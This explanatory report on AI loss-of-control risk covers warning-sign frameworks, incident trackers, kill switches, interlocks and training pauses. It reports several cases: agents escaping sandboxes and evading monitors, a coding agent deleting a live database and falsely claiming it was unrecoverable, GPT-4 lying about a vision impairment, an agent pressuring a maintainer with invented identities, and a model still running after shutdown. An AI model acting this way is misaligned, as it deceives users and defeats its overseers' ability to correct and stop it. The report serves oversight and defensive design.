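A warning sign gives people a reason to expect an event without proving that it will happen. Tanks moving towards a border may mean an invasion or only an exercise, and a general who waits for proof won't have it until the attack begins. A sign is useful if it appears early enough for people to respond, somebody can observe it, and people have agreed what to do when they see it. Knight Capital's 97 e-mails came early and were easy to observe, but nobody had to act on them, and OpenAI's June alert failed in much the same way.

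### Seven indicators and a scale

During the Cold War, American intelligence analysts drew up lists of warning signs to anticipate missile launches and troop deployments. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) adapt this practice to AI in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a paper for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank. They distinguish an indicator, a behaviour that analysts decide in advance to look for, from an indication, documented evidence that the behaviour has occurred. They propose seven indicators and describe 11 cases. The last column shows how many cases they assign to each indicator, and some cases fall under more than one.

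| Indicator | Meaning | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Secretly pursuing other goals while appearing aligned | 4 |
| Deception | Creating false beliefs in people by misstatement or omission | 3 |
| Manipulation | Exploiting vulnerable users, or working on operators or other AI systems to get around controls | 1 |
| Self-preserving behaviour | Avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement | 4 |
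| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Obtaining access, permissions, data or human help without permission | 0 |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursuing a wrong goal that worked in training | 2 |
| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually losing safety properties after release | 1 |

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that all seven have appeared, although they assign none of the 11 cases to resource acquisition. One of their examples seems to fit that category. In tests before its release, GPT-4 hired an online worker to solve a puzzle designed to keep out robots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment.

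The cases vary widely in quality. In one of the few from real use, a coding assistant deleted a live database in 2025 during a freeze on changes. It then created over 4,000 fake user records and falsely claimed that nobody could reverse the deletion, which delayed the recovery. Among the weaker cases, security flaws in about 12 per cent of some 7,700 AI-generated files are counted as goal misgeneralisation. People write insecure code too, so without a comparison this is weak evidence about control. Most of the other cases come from experiments, which have the weaknesses already described.

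The framework also has a scale:

- Level 0: nobody has observed any of the signs.
- Level 1: signs appear only in research or controlled tests.
- Level 2: isolated incidents occur in real use, or several research findings point to the same indicator.
- Level 3: incidents form a pattern across different uses, or two or more indicators appear in the same system.
- Level 4: incidents are widespread, three or more indicators appear in a single case, and there is evidence of concealment and measurable harm.
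- Level 5: controls have fundamentally failed and corrective measures do not work.

The February report took no position on the current level. In August, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) rated the summer's incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AISI as Level 2. All of them involved unauthorised resource acquisition, the only indicator that had no case in February.

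The wording of the scale would also support a higher level. IST found two indicators in the Hugging Face break-in, which matches part of the description of Level 3. In the most serious AISI case, an agent invented online identities to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code. IST found three indicators in that case, which it lists as a feature of Level 4. Level 4 would be hard to justify because the incidents were not widespread and AISI found no resulting harm in its case, but careful analysts who agree on the facts could still choose different levels.

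This matters more because the levels are meant to trigger a response. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues say organisations should adopt proportionate safeguards, but leave the specifics to later publications, so an official who learned that the world had moved from Level 2 to Level 3 would not know from the scale what to do.

### Predicting failures from smaller tests

IST's indicators are mostly behaviours, so a weak system and a powerful one could show the same sign. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) also considers what a system is able to do. It borrows from criminology the idea that harmful conduct requires motivation, capability and weak control at the same time. It divides these three factors into 13 aspects and measures them with 29 sets of tasks.

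| Factor | Aspects | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned motive | Curiosity beyond the task, self-preservation, power-seeking, favouring AI over people, telling users what they want to hear | The last two were the most pronounced, often around 0.5 or higher |
| Harm-enabling capability | Autonomy, cyber skill, knowledge relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Weapons knowledge varied little (0.58 to 0.74), autonomy and cyber skill much more |
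| Monitoring evasion | Situational awareness, deliberate underperformance, deception, persuasion, sabotage | Awareness averaged 0.71, sabotage 0.21 and underperformance 0.18 |

They then multiply the factors:

loss-of-control score = motive × capability × evasion

The factors are multiplied, so a model that scores zero on any of them gets zero overall. This is because a capable system with no bad motive, or a badly motivated one that monitors always catch, is not expected to escape control. The 13 models scored between 0.06 and 0.17. These scores look small partly because multiplying fractions gives a smaller number, so even a model with 0.55 on every factor would score about 0.17.

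The models came from eight companies and included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but none of the models behind the summer's break-ins. More capable models did not always score higher. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were similarly capable, but Gemini 3 Pro was more prone to failure because it did more to evade monitoring. Letting Alibaba's Qwen models reason at length before answering raised their motive scores by 18 to 33 per cent.

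To test whether the score predicts failure, Huang and colleagues ran the models through 400 longer simulations. A model failed if it completed a harmful objective and a monitoring model, GPT-4.1, did not catch it. Across the 13 models, the correlation between score and failure rate was 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.54 to 0.95. The correlation fell to 0.57 for individual scenarios, so the score is better at comparing models than at predicting which situations will go wrong.

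Some of the simulations also pushed the models towards harm. In one, the agent had instructions to save working attack code in a hidden folder before deleting the original. Obeying such an order is closer to misuse than to loss of control. The correlation shows that one set of artificial tests predicts the results of another, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge the need for more realistic simulations.

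Their framework connects warning signs to actions better than IST's does. They took a Qwen model that failed in 32 per cent of the simulations and trained it only on the motives where it had scored badly. Its failure rate fell to 25 per cent, the same as when they trained it on all five motives, but it lost less of its general ability. Telling the monitor which kinds of evasion to expect brought the rate down to 22 per cent, which is a real improvement but still too high for the model to be considered safe.

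### Growing ability

The best-known measure of growing ability is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, gave 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR evaluated Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours.

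METR considers time-horizon measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and it said its June figures were not robust. The time horizon therefore shows that ability has grown enormously, but it can no longer show how fast the newest models are improving. It also does not measure whether a model will stay within its authorised scope. An agent with a longer horizon can get further without help, whether it is working inside or outside that scope.

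A change in how models handle the same barrier may be a better sign of cyber skill than a score. According to IST, OpenAI disclosed in July that newer models had got through a weakness in its sandbox that earlier models had run into and given up on. In a related case, an OpenAI model spent about an hour finding a way out of its sandbox to post its results publicly on GitHub, although it had been told to post them only on Slack.

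### Losing sight of what a system is doing

Some warning signs, such as a model's awareness that it is being tested, are worrying because they make other signs harder to interpret. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite tests by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which models misbehaved less when they recognised a test. Anthropic's 2025 study found the same.

Most models in Huang and colleagues' tests recognised their situation well, but few made much use of that knowledge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was highly aware of its situation but reluctant to act against its monitors, while Gemini 3 Pro was much more willing. A model's awareness that it is being tested is therefore a weak sign of bad intentions, though it does cast doubt on good test results.

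Monitors also rely on models writing out their reasoning. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues list concealed reasoning among the behaviours that researchers have already observed, but the studies they cite are less alarming. One found that models do not always disclose their reasoning. Another, *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, found that models needed detailed strategies or repeated optimisation to evade monitoring. A warning sign would be a model that completes hard tasks with little written reasoning, or whose stated reasons no longer match its actions. Either change would weaken much of the basis for METR's confidence that agents could not easily hide a large rogue deployment.

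People outside the AI companies see much less, but Bollinger and colleagues list 12 traces that they could look for. The experts they interviewed favoured two signs in an agent's output: far more work than the task requires, and very sophisticated methods applied to a trivial goal. Another trace is unexpected network traffic to the few companies that run the most capable models. Activity at all hours and at inhuman speed is a poor sign, because ordinary software can easily produce it. Bollinger and colleagues have not been able to test their list on a confirmed case, and conclude that no one can detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence from public sources alone. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that detection has fallen behind what the systems can do.

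### Counting incidents

The Loss of Control Observatory, an AISI-funded project of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, looks for warning signs in everyday use. It searches conversations with AI systems that people share on X for deception, ignored instructions and similar behaviour. It recorded an average of 11.3 reports a day in the 30 days to 7 August 2026. The OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, puts the July total at over 300, nearly double June's.

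That increase could have several causes:

reports = number of uses × incidents per use × share that someone notices and posts

Reports of strange behaviour can rise even if agents become no more dangerous. If, to use invented figures, people used agents 30 per cent more in July than in June and were 50 per cent more likely to post about strange behaviour, reports would rise by 95 per cent (1.3 × 1.5 = 1.95). Hugging Face announced its break-in on 16 July, which gave people an obvious reason to look for similar behaviour and post about it.

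Collecting posts from X introduces other biases. People who post there are not typical users, they tend to share what is striking, and a screenshot can leave out the instruction that explains an agent's behaviour. The method also misses incidents inside companies and any deception that goes unnoticed. But it is fast, and it can pick up behaviour that developers have not disclosed.

The *Agent Incident Registry*, a database run by the vendor Enkrypt AI, has stricter requirements. Every record needs a source and a word-for-word quotation, and the count excludes anything that cannot be verified. This should reduce false reports, but the registry can only include incidents that somebody has documented. It also covers attacks on agents, so its total would not be comparable with the Observatory's.

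Other trackers depend heavily on what developers choose to publish. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* draws 21 cases from Anthropic's reports on its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. A company that publishes more will appear more often, so these counts don't measure how dangerous each company's models are. METR warns that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or kept to themselves.

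A general database may contain few incidents of the kind that caused alarm in 2026. According to MIT's *incident overview*, which uses a language model to classify reports from the AI Incident Database, only 2 per cent of incidents happened before a system's release. The Hugging Face attack came from a test and was carried out mostly by an unreleased model. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) write in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that public reports also usually lack an agent's reasoning and browser history, which investigators need to work out why an incident happened.

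### More danger or more reports?

New reporting rules can raise the number of reported incidents even if actual incidents don't increase. OpenAI's six September disclosures, for example, came with a new system for making them, according to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*. Better signs of growing danger would be ones that increased use and reporting couldn't explain.

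| Sign of growing danger | Evidence in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Newer models break rules more often in the same test | AISI and Anthropic have published rates, but these do not form a trend |
| Newer models get past barriers that stopped older ones | OpenAI reported this about its sandbox |
| Incidents occur in ordinary use as well as in tests | Anthropic reported several in October, with minimal real-world impact |
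| Several indicators appear in one case | IST found three in one AISI case |
| Activity continues after people order it to stop | OpenAI found a model version running six days after staff had reported a full shutdown, with little traffic |
| Harm becomes greater or harder to end | No disclosed incident went beyond a deviation |

The sandbox evidence is the most informative because the result changed while the barrier stayed the same. The October incidents matter because they happened in regular use, which makes them harder to attribute to the design of a test. Eurasia Review points out that in the tests AISI reported in August, it had switched off safeguards and deliberately allowed internet access, and that it saw no clear sign of similar activity elsewhere. Eurasia Review suggests that the first clear sign of lost control may be an operation that continues after the responsible person has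 ordered it to stop. This would be strong evidence, but it might come too late to serve as a warning.

Debjani Ghosh, a fellow at the Indian government think tank NITI Aayog, rejects the idea that OpenAI's agents show that AI is out of control. In The Tribune's *OpenAI agents not proof AI is 'out of control', need stronger guardrails*, she blames people for setting the wrong boundaries and rewards, and calls the result "specification failure". She is right that the incidents are not proof, and her explanation fits much of what investigators found. But the incidents can still be a warning, because a badly designed reward becomes more dangerous as the agent pursuing it gets more capable.

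Her view can be tested. If bad rewards and boundaries are the whole problem, developers who correct them should see fewer violations, even from more capable models. AISI or another tester could give each new model the same tasks, tools and internet access, and publish the number of runs and violations. A rise in the violation rate would then be hard to attribute to publicity.

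## What must be built into a system so that people can stop it?

Detecting that an agent has exceeded its limits does little good unless somebody can then stop it. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that on 20 August 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on running AI agents, in response to that year's incidents. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* quotes the agency's advice that organisations should "always be able to 'pull the plug'". Most of the guidance concerns what to build beforehand, because how well operators can stop an agent depends on how well they know what it can reach.

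Suppose a care home with 60 residents uses an AI agent to read its temperature and air-quality sensors, adjust its gas boiler and ventilation, and order repairs. In a single January night, a faulty agent could leave frail residents cold, overheat the boiler or spend the year's maintenance budget.

### What the agent can reach

The agent has to read every sensor, but it only needs to change each room's target temperature and the fan speeds. The home's control system can limit the agent's login to fan speeds and targets between 18 and 24 degrees, and reject every other change, including changes to the boiler's own settings. A reasoning error, a lost instruction or an attacker then cannot make the agent turn the heating off.

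This check has to sit outside the model. The NCSC suggests repeating critical instructions during long tasks, in case the software drops them when it shortens the history, but it tells organisations not to rely on instructions alone. According to Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), Perplexity, CrowdStrike and others that commented on agent security to the US standards institute NIST also want at least one layer of ordinary, predictable code that enforces limits from outside the model. One filing cited attacks that got past models' own defences more than 90 per cent of the time when attackers adapted to those defences.

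For networks, the NCSC likewise recommends blocking every connection by default and allowing only the necessary ones. Its four-level scale ranges from unrestricted access to no outside network, with the model running on local computers. The care home would fall in between, since its agent needs a weather forecast and a few suppliers' ordering pages.

Narrow permissions make the agent less useful. If a fan fails and the only firm with the part is not on the approved list, the agent has to wait for a person to approve the purchase. After the third such request, the manager may be tempted to approve every supplier in the country. Even well-chosen limits allow some harmful actions, such as setting all 60 rooms to 18 degrees on the coldest night of the year.

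An outsider might also use the agent's permissions. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the full text of the joint guidance that CISA and its partners issued in May, describes an attacker who takes over a minor tool used by a purchasing agent and through it changes contracts and approves payments. In the care home, a contractor cannot place orders, but hidden text in the contractor's quotation might get the agent to place one.

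The NCSC also wants each agent to have its own identity, separate from any person's. The home could use one agent to run the heating and another to order repairs, each with its own login. If the repairs agent misbehaves, staff can cut it off and keep the heating running. If the two agents shared a login, as many of OpenAI's test agents did, staff would have to cut off both, and the records would not show which agent had done what. Separate logins mean more administration, and they fail if an agent finds somebody else's login, as the PocketOS agent did. To make that harder, a separate program can add the password to each request without showing it to the agent.

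Logins that expire can stop an agent without anyone sending it a command. If the heating agent's login lasts an hour and only a separate program can renew it, people can end the agent's authority within the hour by halting renewal, even if a stop order never arrives. Jim Sherlock, a security executive quoted in IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, recommends time limits like this so that "agents don't operate in perpetuity". However, a failed renewal will also stop an agent that is working properly.

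### Approval and spending limits

Approval is most useful for actions that staff can't easily reverse, because stopping the agent afterwards would come too late. Examples are ordering a £14,000 boiler and draining a heating system, which staff can't easily refill before the building gets cold. Approval is less useful for a one-degree change in a bedroom, which staff can reverse within an hour.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise that the people who design or run a system should decide which actions need approval, and never leave that decision to the agent. Otherwise, an agent could avoid seeking approval for a new boiler by classifying it as a spare part.

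Waiting for approval delays urgent work, and people soon get used to saying yes. Anthropic's hired testers refused only about one dangerous command in seven, so the home should ask its manager rarely and give her enough information to decide. The Observer opinion piece *Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton Call for A.I. Safeguards* (2026) calls for a second approver for consequential actions. This helps if the second person checks the boiler in person, but adds little if both people read the same summary written by the agent.

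If orders above £500 need approval, an agent could get around the rule by splitting the £14,000 job into 28 orders of £500. A cap of £2,000 in any seven days, enforced by the bank, would prevent this because, unlike Knight Capital's limit, it would block payments. The cap also restricts the rate of harm in the harm-before-stop formula, so if the agent goes wrong at the start of a four-day holiday, when nobody is watching, the home loses at most £2,000.

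The cap has to apply to the whole account, because ten sub-agents with a £2,000 cap each could together spend £20,000. A £3,000 repair to a burst pipe would also have to wait until someone raised the cap. The home could similarly limit the heating by letting the agent change a target temperature by no more than one degree an hour. Night staff would have time to notice a room getting colder, but the agent could not respond quickly to a sudden frost.

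### Records the agent cannot rewrite

In 1995 the trader Nick Leeson brought down the British bank Barings with about £827 million of losses. He could hide the losses because he also ran the office that recorded and settled his trades. Observer argues that, for the same reason, no AI agent should be able to alter the only authoritative record of what it did.

The care home can get most of its records from systems other than the agent. The heating controller logs each command it receives, the supplier keeps its orders and the bank keeps its payments. If the agent reports ordering one pump but the supplier's records show six, the manager knows to believe the supplier. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by a co-founder of a security company, recommends treating an agent's account of itself as a claim, not evidence.

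Agents may delete records without intending to hide anything. In one scenario from the joint guidance, someone asks a software-update agent to install a patch and also "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its permissions allow it. The guidance therefore recommends preventing agents from writing to logs and holding any request to delete a log until a person has reviewed it.

Records also have to last long enough for people to investigate incidents that are discovered or reported late. According to TechRadar, a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, and OpenAI told Australia about a breach 84 days after it happened. Many organisations delete logs after 90 days, which would have left little time to investigate either case.

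Keeping records for longer takes up storage and raises privacy questions, since a care home's sensor logs may show when residents are in their rooms. Records can also be wrong. If a thermometer sticks at 21 degrees, every log will show that temperature even if the room is cold, so the home needs a second thermometer that the agent doesn't use. Someone also has to read the records for them to help people stop the system.

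### Interlocks and industrial safety

A boiler has a cut-out that shuts off the fuel if the water gets too hot. The cut-out has its own temperature sensor and no network connection, and a person has to go down to the basement to reset it. Even if an AI agent controlling the boiler got past its limits and commanded a temperature of 200 degrees, the cut-out would still work. This kind of device is called an interlock, and engineers in the chemical, rail and power industries have decades of experience designing them.

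IEC 61508, the international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems, codifies much of that experience. Engineers who follow it identify each hazard, decide how much protection it requires and assign that protection to a specific safety function. They keep this function independent enough of the ordinary controls that one fault is unlikely to disable both.

They also put a number on its reliability. For protection that acts only occasionally, the standard has four safety integrity levels. At the lowest, the protection fails on between one in 10 and one in 100 of the occasions that call for it, and each higher level is ten times stricter. For a simple device with faults that nobody would notice between tests, an approximate formula is:

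chance of failure when it matters ≈ hidden faults per year × years between tests ÷ 2

We divide by two because, on average, a fault arises halfway between tests. If the boiler's cut-out develops a hidden fault once in 100 years and an engineer tests it every year, the chance that it fails when the boiler overheats is about 0.5 per cent. If the engineer tests it only every ten years, the chance rises to about 5 per cent, which on this measure alone moves the device from the second level to the lowest.

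Independent protection also works well in a building run by an AI agent, because the cut-out responds to the water temperature, whatever the cause. Nobody has to understand the model or find out whether any harm was intended. Regular testing works there too.

The reliability figures are much harder to apply to the agent. An engineer can estimate how often a relay fails from the record of thousands of similar relays. Software does not wear out, so the standard relies on careful specification, design and testing to prevent mistakes. But nobody can write a complete specification for a language model and check the model against it, and the supplier may replace the model with a new version overnight. The home can use an agent to run the heating, but should not rely on it for protection.

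Duplication is also less effective with learned systems. Two protective devices that each fail independently once in 100 times will fail together only once in 10,000. The joint guidance suggests having agents check each other's outputs, but two copies of the same model are far from independent. If one misreads a contractor's e-mail, the other will probably misread it too, so the pair may be little better than one. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that the practices NIST, CISA and the NSA published in October recommend that investigations include cross-checks by models from outside the family involved in the incident.

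The 0.5 per cent figure covers random faults, such as a worn relay, but an agent may also look for a way round the cut-out. The October practices tell operators to expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". The figure would mean very little if the cut-out had a settings page on the same network as the agent.

Keeping the cut-out off the network may not be enough, because this agent also orders repairs. After a series of false alarms, it could send a contractor a work order to raise the cut-out's limit, and the contractor might do it. The home therefore needs a rule that only a named person can order work on safety equipment.

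Each false alarm from an interlock leaves the building without heating until somebody resets the boiler, and a caretaker who has been down to the basement three times in one night may be tempted to bypass the device. Interlocks also work only for problems a sensor can detect, such as an overheating boiler. No sensor detects an unnecessary repair order, so the home still needs approvals and caps for such orders.

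### A safe state that is not simply off

The right safe state depends on the danger. For many machines it is off, but turning off the heating and ventilation in a care home in January could do more harm than a mildly faulty agent. A better safe state would have ordinary thermostats hold every room at 21 degrees and the fans run at a fixed speed. The ordering agent would place no new orders, and a named member of staff would take over urgent repairs. In a fire, the alarm system would override these settings and stop any fans that could spread smoke.

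The joint guidance recommends that agents, by default, stop in uncertain cases and refer them to a person, and that systems keep some functions working when others fail. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the October practices call for shutdown policies that also cover cases where monitoring fails or somebody tampers with it. In the care home, the thermostats would take over if the controller's log stopped updating for five minutes. This makes sense because nobody at the home could tell what the agent was doing during that time, although a loose cable would also trigger the change.

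A safe state addresses cases where people can stop a system but don't dare to. It requires the home to maintain thermostats it hardly ever uses and train staff to work without the agent. It can also stop being safe without anyone noticing. If the home adds a new wing and connects its radiators only to the agent, switching to the old thermostats will leave that wing cold. To catch such problems, staff have to switch to the safe state for a day, first in mild weather and then in cold, and measure the room temperatures.

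### Why a kill switch is harder than it sounds

If the agents begin ordering the wrong repairs at 1 a.m. and the night nurse presses a button that ends their main process, several things could still continue.

| What continues | Example in the care home | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated work | A sub-agent is still asking firms for quotations | Cutting its link to the model and revoking its login |
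| Scheduled jobs | The heating controller will slow the fans at 3 a.m. | Deleting the job from the controller |
| Instructions already sent | A supplier has an order for six pumps | Asking the supplier to cancel, perhaps for a fee |
| Valid logins | Another program can still use the agent's access token | Revoking the token at the service that accepts it |
| Copies elsewhere | The same model runs in other buildings | Action by whoever runs those copies |

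The NCSC therefore warns that stopping an agent's process may not be enough. Operators may also have to restrict its network access and cut the connection to the computers that run the model. Without a model, the sub-agent in the first row cannot produce its next step. But the fan change will still happen, because it is already in the controller's timetable and needs no AI.

ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a NIST workshop similarly found that isolating one computer may not stop an agent that can reach several tools and services. An opinion piece in Gulf News warns that people may see a quiet dashboard and think the trouble is over while other systems are still processing earlier instructions. Stopping further changes also doesn't correct the ones already made, so someone still has to cancel the pumps.

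The copies matter less to the care home than the other rows do, because they have no access to its boiler, but they matter much more to a government that wants to halt a model everywhere. A provider can switch off the copies it runs, but not those that other people run from published weights. Jason Rebholz, a security executive quoted by IT Brew, compares a universal switch to trying to shut down the internet globally.

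A switch that stops many systems at once can cause widespread damage. If the supplier runs the same service for 300 buildings and the old thermostats have stopped working in 5 per cent of them, shutting down the service will leave 15 buildings without heating in the same hour. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio, quoted in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, warns that companies could lose whole workflows overnight. The Indian Express (2026) adds that hackers could take over a kill switch. A tested safe state reduces both problems, because an attacker who triggered the switch would only put the buildings back on their thermostats.

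People also need to know in advance who may use the stop control. A night nurse, for example, should be able to stop the agents without waking anyone for permission, because a needless stop does little harm if the system has a good safe state. Restarting the agents should require more people, such as the manager and an engineer, because they have to find out what went wrong.

Stopping a system can still work. According to Eurasia Review, the UK's AI Security Institute noticed unusual data transfers during a test in July, ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. The institute controlled those machines, so this was much easier than tracking down work spread across other companies' systems.

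Some people in the industry think limiting an agent's access matters more than having an off button. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, by an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot, argues that an organisation should know which logins and network paths an agent can use, and be able to revoke any one of them without disturbing anything else. On this view, an emergency shutdown power would not have prevented Anthropic's break-ins during testing, but a better map of the test's connections would have helped.

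Agents can act faster than people can respond, which is a good reason to limit their access in advance rather than rely on a stop button. A button would have been little use at PocketOS, where the deletion took nine seconds, but a login without permission to delete would have prevented it. Limits on access also work when nobody has detected the problem.

But limits only cover misuse that somebody anticipated, and the Hugging Face agents got through several limits that OpenAI thought were in place. Their attack took hours to spread, so a quick stop would have prevented much of the damage. In the care home, permissions and the boiler's cut-out should deal with the worst dangers, leaving the nurse's button for problems that develop slowly enough for her to notice.

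### The stand-down drill

An organisation can find out whether its stop mechanism works by trying it. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* calls this a stand-down drill, which tests whether agents ordered to stop have lost their access and ceased all activity. The article argues that organisations should run the drill on agents working as a team, and give the agents no access to real systems until they pass. Testing agents singly would have missed the message board that OpenAI's agents used to share work.

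Tsipursky, in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, proposes a drill for network operators that would also suit the care home. On a mild day, the manager asks the agents to do some harmless work. They change the temperature in five empty rooms, order a filter from a dummy supplier, hand part of the job to a sub-agent and schedule a fan change for 40 minutes later. Halfway through, she withdraws their permissions. An engineer then checks:

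- whether the heating controller logged any command after the stop
- whether the dummy supplier received another order
- whether each of the old logins still works
- whether any agent or sub-agent is still running
- whether the fans change speed after 40 minutes
- whether the thermostats took over and kept the rooms warm

The engineer has to check the other systems' records, because the agents' own software may show a successful stop while something else keeps running. The drill also has to last long enough to catch delayed actions. If everyone goes home after 20 minutes, it will miss the scheduled fan change. The time of the last unauthorised action is worth recording because it shows how long the stop takes.

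A drill takes staff time and carries a small risk of causing the disruption it is meant to prevent. It can also give false comfort, because a stop that fails about one time in five could still pass twelve monthly drills in a row, and even that assumes nothing in the building changed during the year. A drill will not reveal a connection that nobody thought to check, or one that exists in the live system but not in the test version. Agents might recognise the exercise and behave well, though this matters less than in most tests, because an agent cannot use a revoked login however it behaves. Tsipursky's drill is a proposal, and there are no results yet to show how often organisations would pass.

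After a real incident, operators should run a similar test before restarting the system. When OpenAI resumed testing with its rebuilt server in July, agents soon got back onto the internet. The October practices advise operators to confirm before restarting that monitors, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work, and to replay the incident to see whether the new controls would have caught it. In the care home, the engineer would send the dummy supplier the same run of pump orders and check that the bank's new cap blocked it.

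## What must companies and governments be able to do?

The care home's manager can switch off her own agents, but she can't make the model's developer pause a training run, and she will hear about a fault in another building only if somebody tells her. Jobs like these fall to AI companies and governments. By early December 2026, official documents or bills covered most of them, but few were binding.

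### Before training and release

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and its code of practice names loss of control as one of them. Companies that don't sign the code must show in another way that they comply with the Act. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has sections on loss of control, advice from outside experts and external reporting of serious incidents. The assessment is the weak point, because safety benchmarks rank models so differently that a model could pass one and fail another.

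In the United States, some states have gone further than Congress. California already requires large developers to report loss of control as a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). In Utah, a Republican sponsored House Bill 286, which would have made large developers publish a safety plan and report safety incidents within 15 days. A committee approved it without dissent. The Republican White House then wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

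President Trump signed an order in June that allows the federal government to assess the national security risks of the most advanced AI systems before their public release, according to Eastern Eye's *After a rogue AI incident, US lawmakers want the power*. Some developers also invite outside testers. On 22 September, METR published a summary of the tests it had run on Claude Opus 5.5 before deployment.

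A check before release would have come too late for Hugging Face, because most of the agents that attacked it ran on a model OpenAI had not released. In October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published practices that call for an earlier check, though they are voluntary. Companies would assess the risk before a training run or test, and their leaders would let it begin only if they were satisfied with the risk, National Law Review reports.

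Outside reviewers can find weaknesses that a developer has missed. In a pilot review, METR and Redwood Research found several in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards. METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

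### Pausing a training run

OpenAI stopped some of its most advanced work several times in 2026. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, it paused research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had also halted reinforcement learning, the reward-based stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold.

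OpenAI estimated that monitoring, just one of the new safeguards, uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the monitored models. A rival that skips monitoring can use that computing power to improve its models.

Anthropic stopped external cyber tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

In September an OpenAI agent got past the company's internet restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ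 reports* (2026).

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day pause. During the pause, it set teams of agents to break out of its closed environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's settings, and used them to escape sandboxes and reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired these weaknesses. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it found no route agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors", which does not rule out routes that take some effort.

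OpenAI now trains its frontier models without internet access. Agents that need websites for their training tasks use an "offline world" of stored pages. The company plans to keep this arrangement until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but it has not explained which safeguards would qualify, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

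The pause led to repairs, but OpenAI alone decided when to stop, what to fix and when to start again. It announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after the event. Under the October practices, companies should document such decisions, including the risk they accept by restarting. An auditor could later use that record to check the decision, but only if someone had the right to send one in.

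### Reporting a control incident

Information sharing is a continuing exchange in which developers, researchers and governments learn from one another, while incident reporting means formally notifying an authority that a qualifying event has happened. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, draws this distinction. Companies can share information informally, but a duty to report must define which events qualify.

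NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines control incidents and near misses. The Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence", so the term covers today's systems as well as imagined future ones. A control incident occurs when agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise human oversight or the limits an operator has set on their task. A near miss is an event in which this was a foreseeable or imminent danger but did not happen.

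An agent can therefore cause a control incident and still stop as soon as somebody tells it to. Under the operational test, control incidents resemble boundary violations more than failures of control. The PocketOS deletion would probably count as a control incident. The e-mail scripts that an OpenAI agent wrote in November but never ran look more like a near miss. The agencies also include physical cases, such as an agent that manipulates actuators without authorisation.

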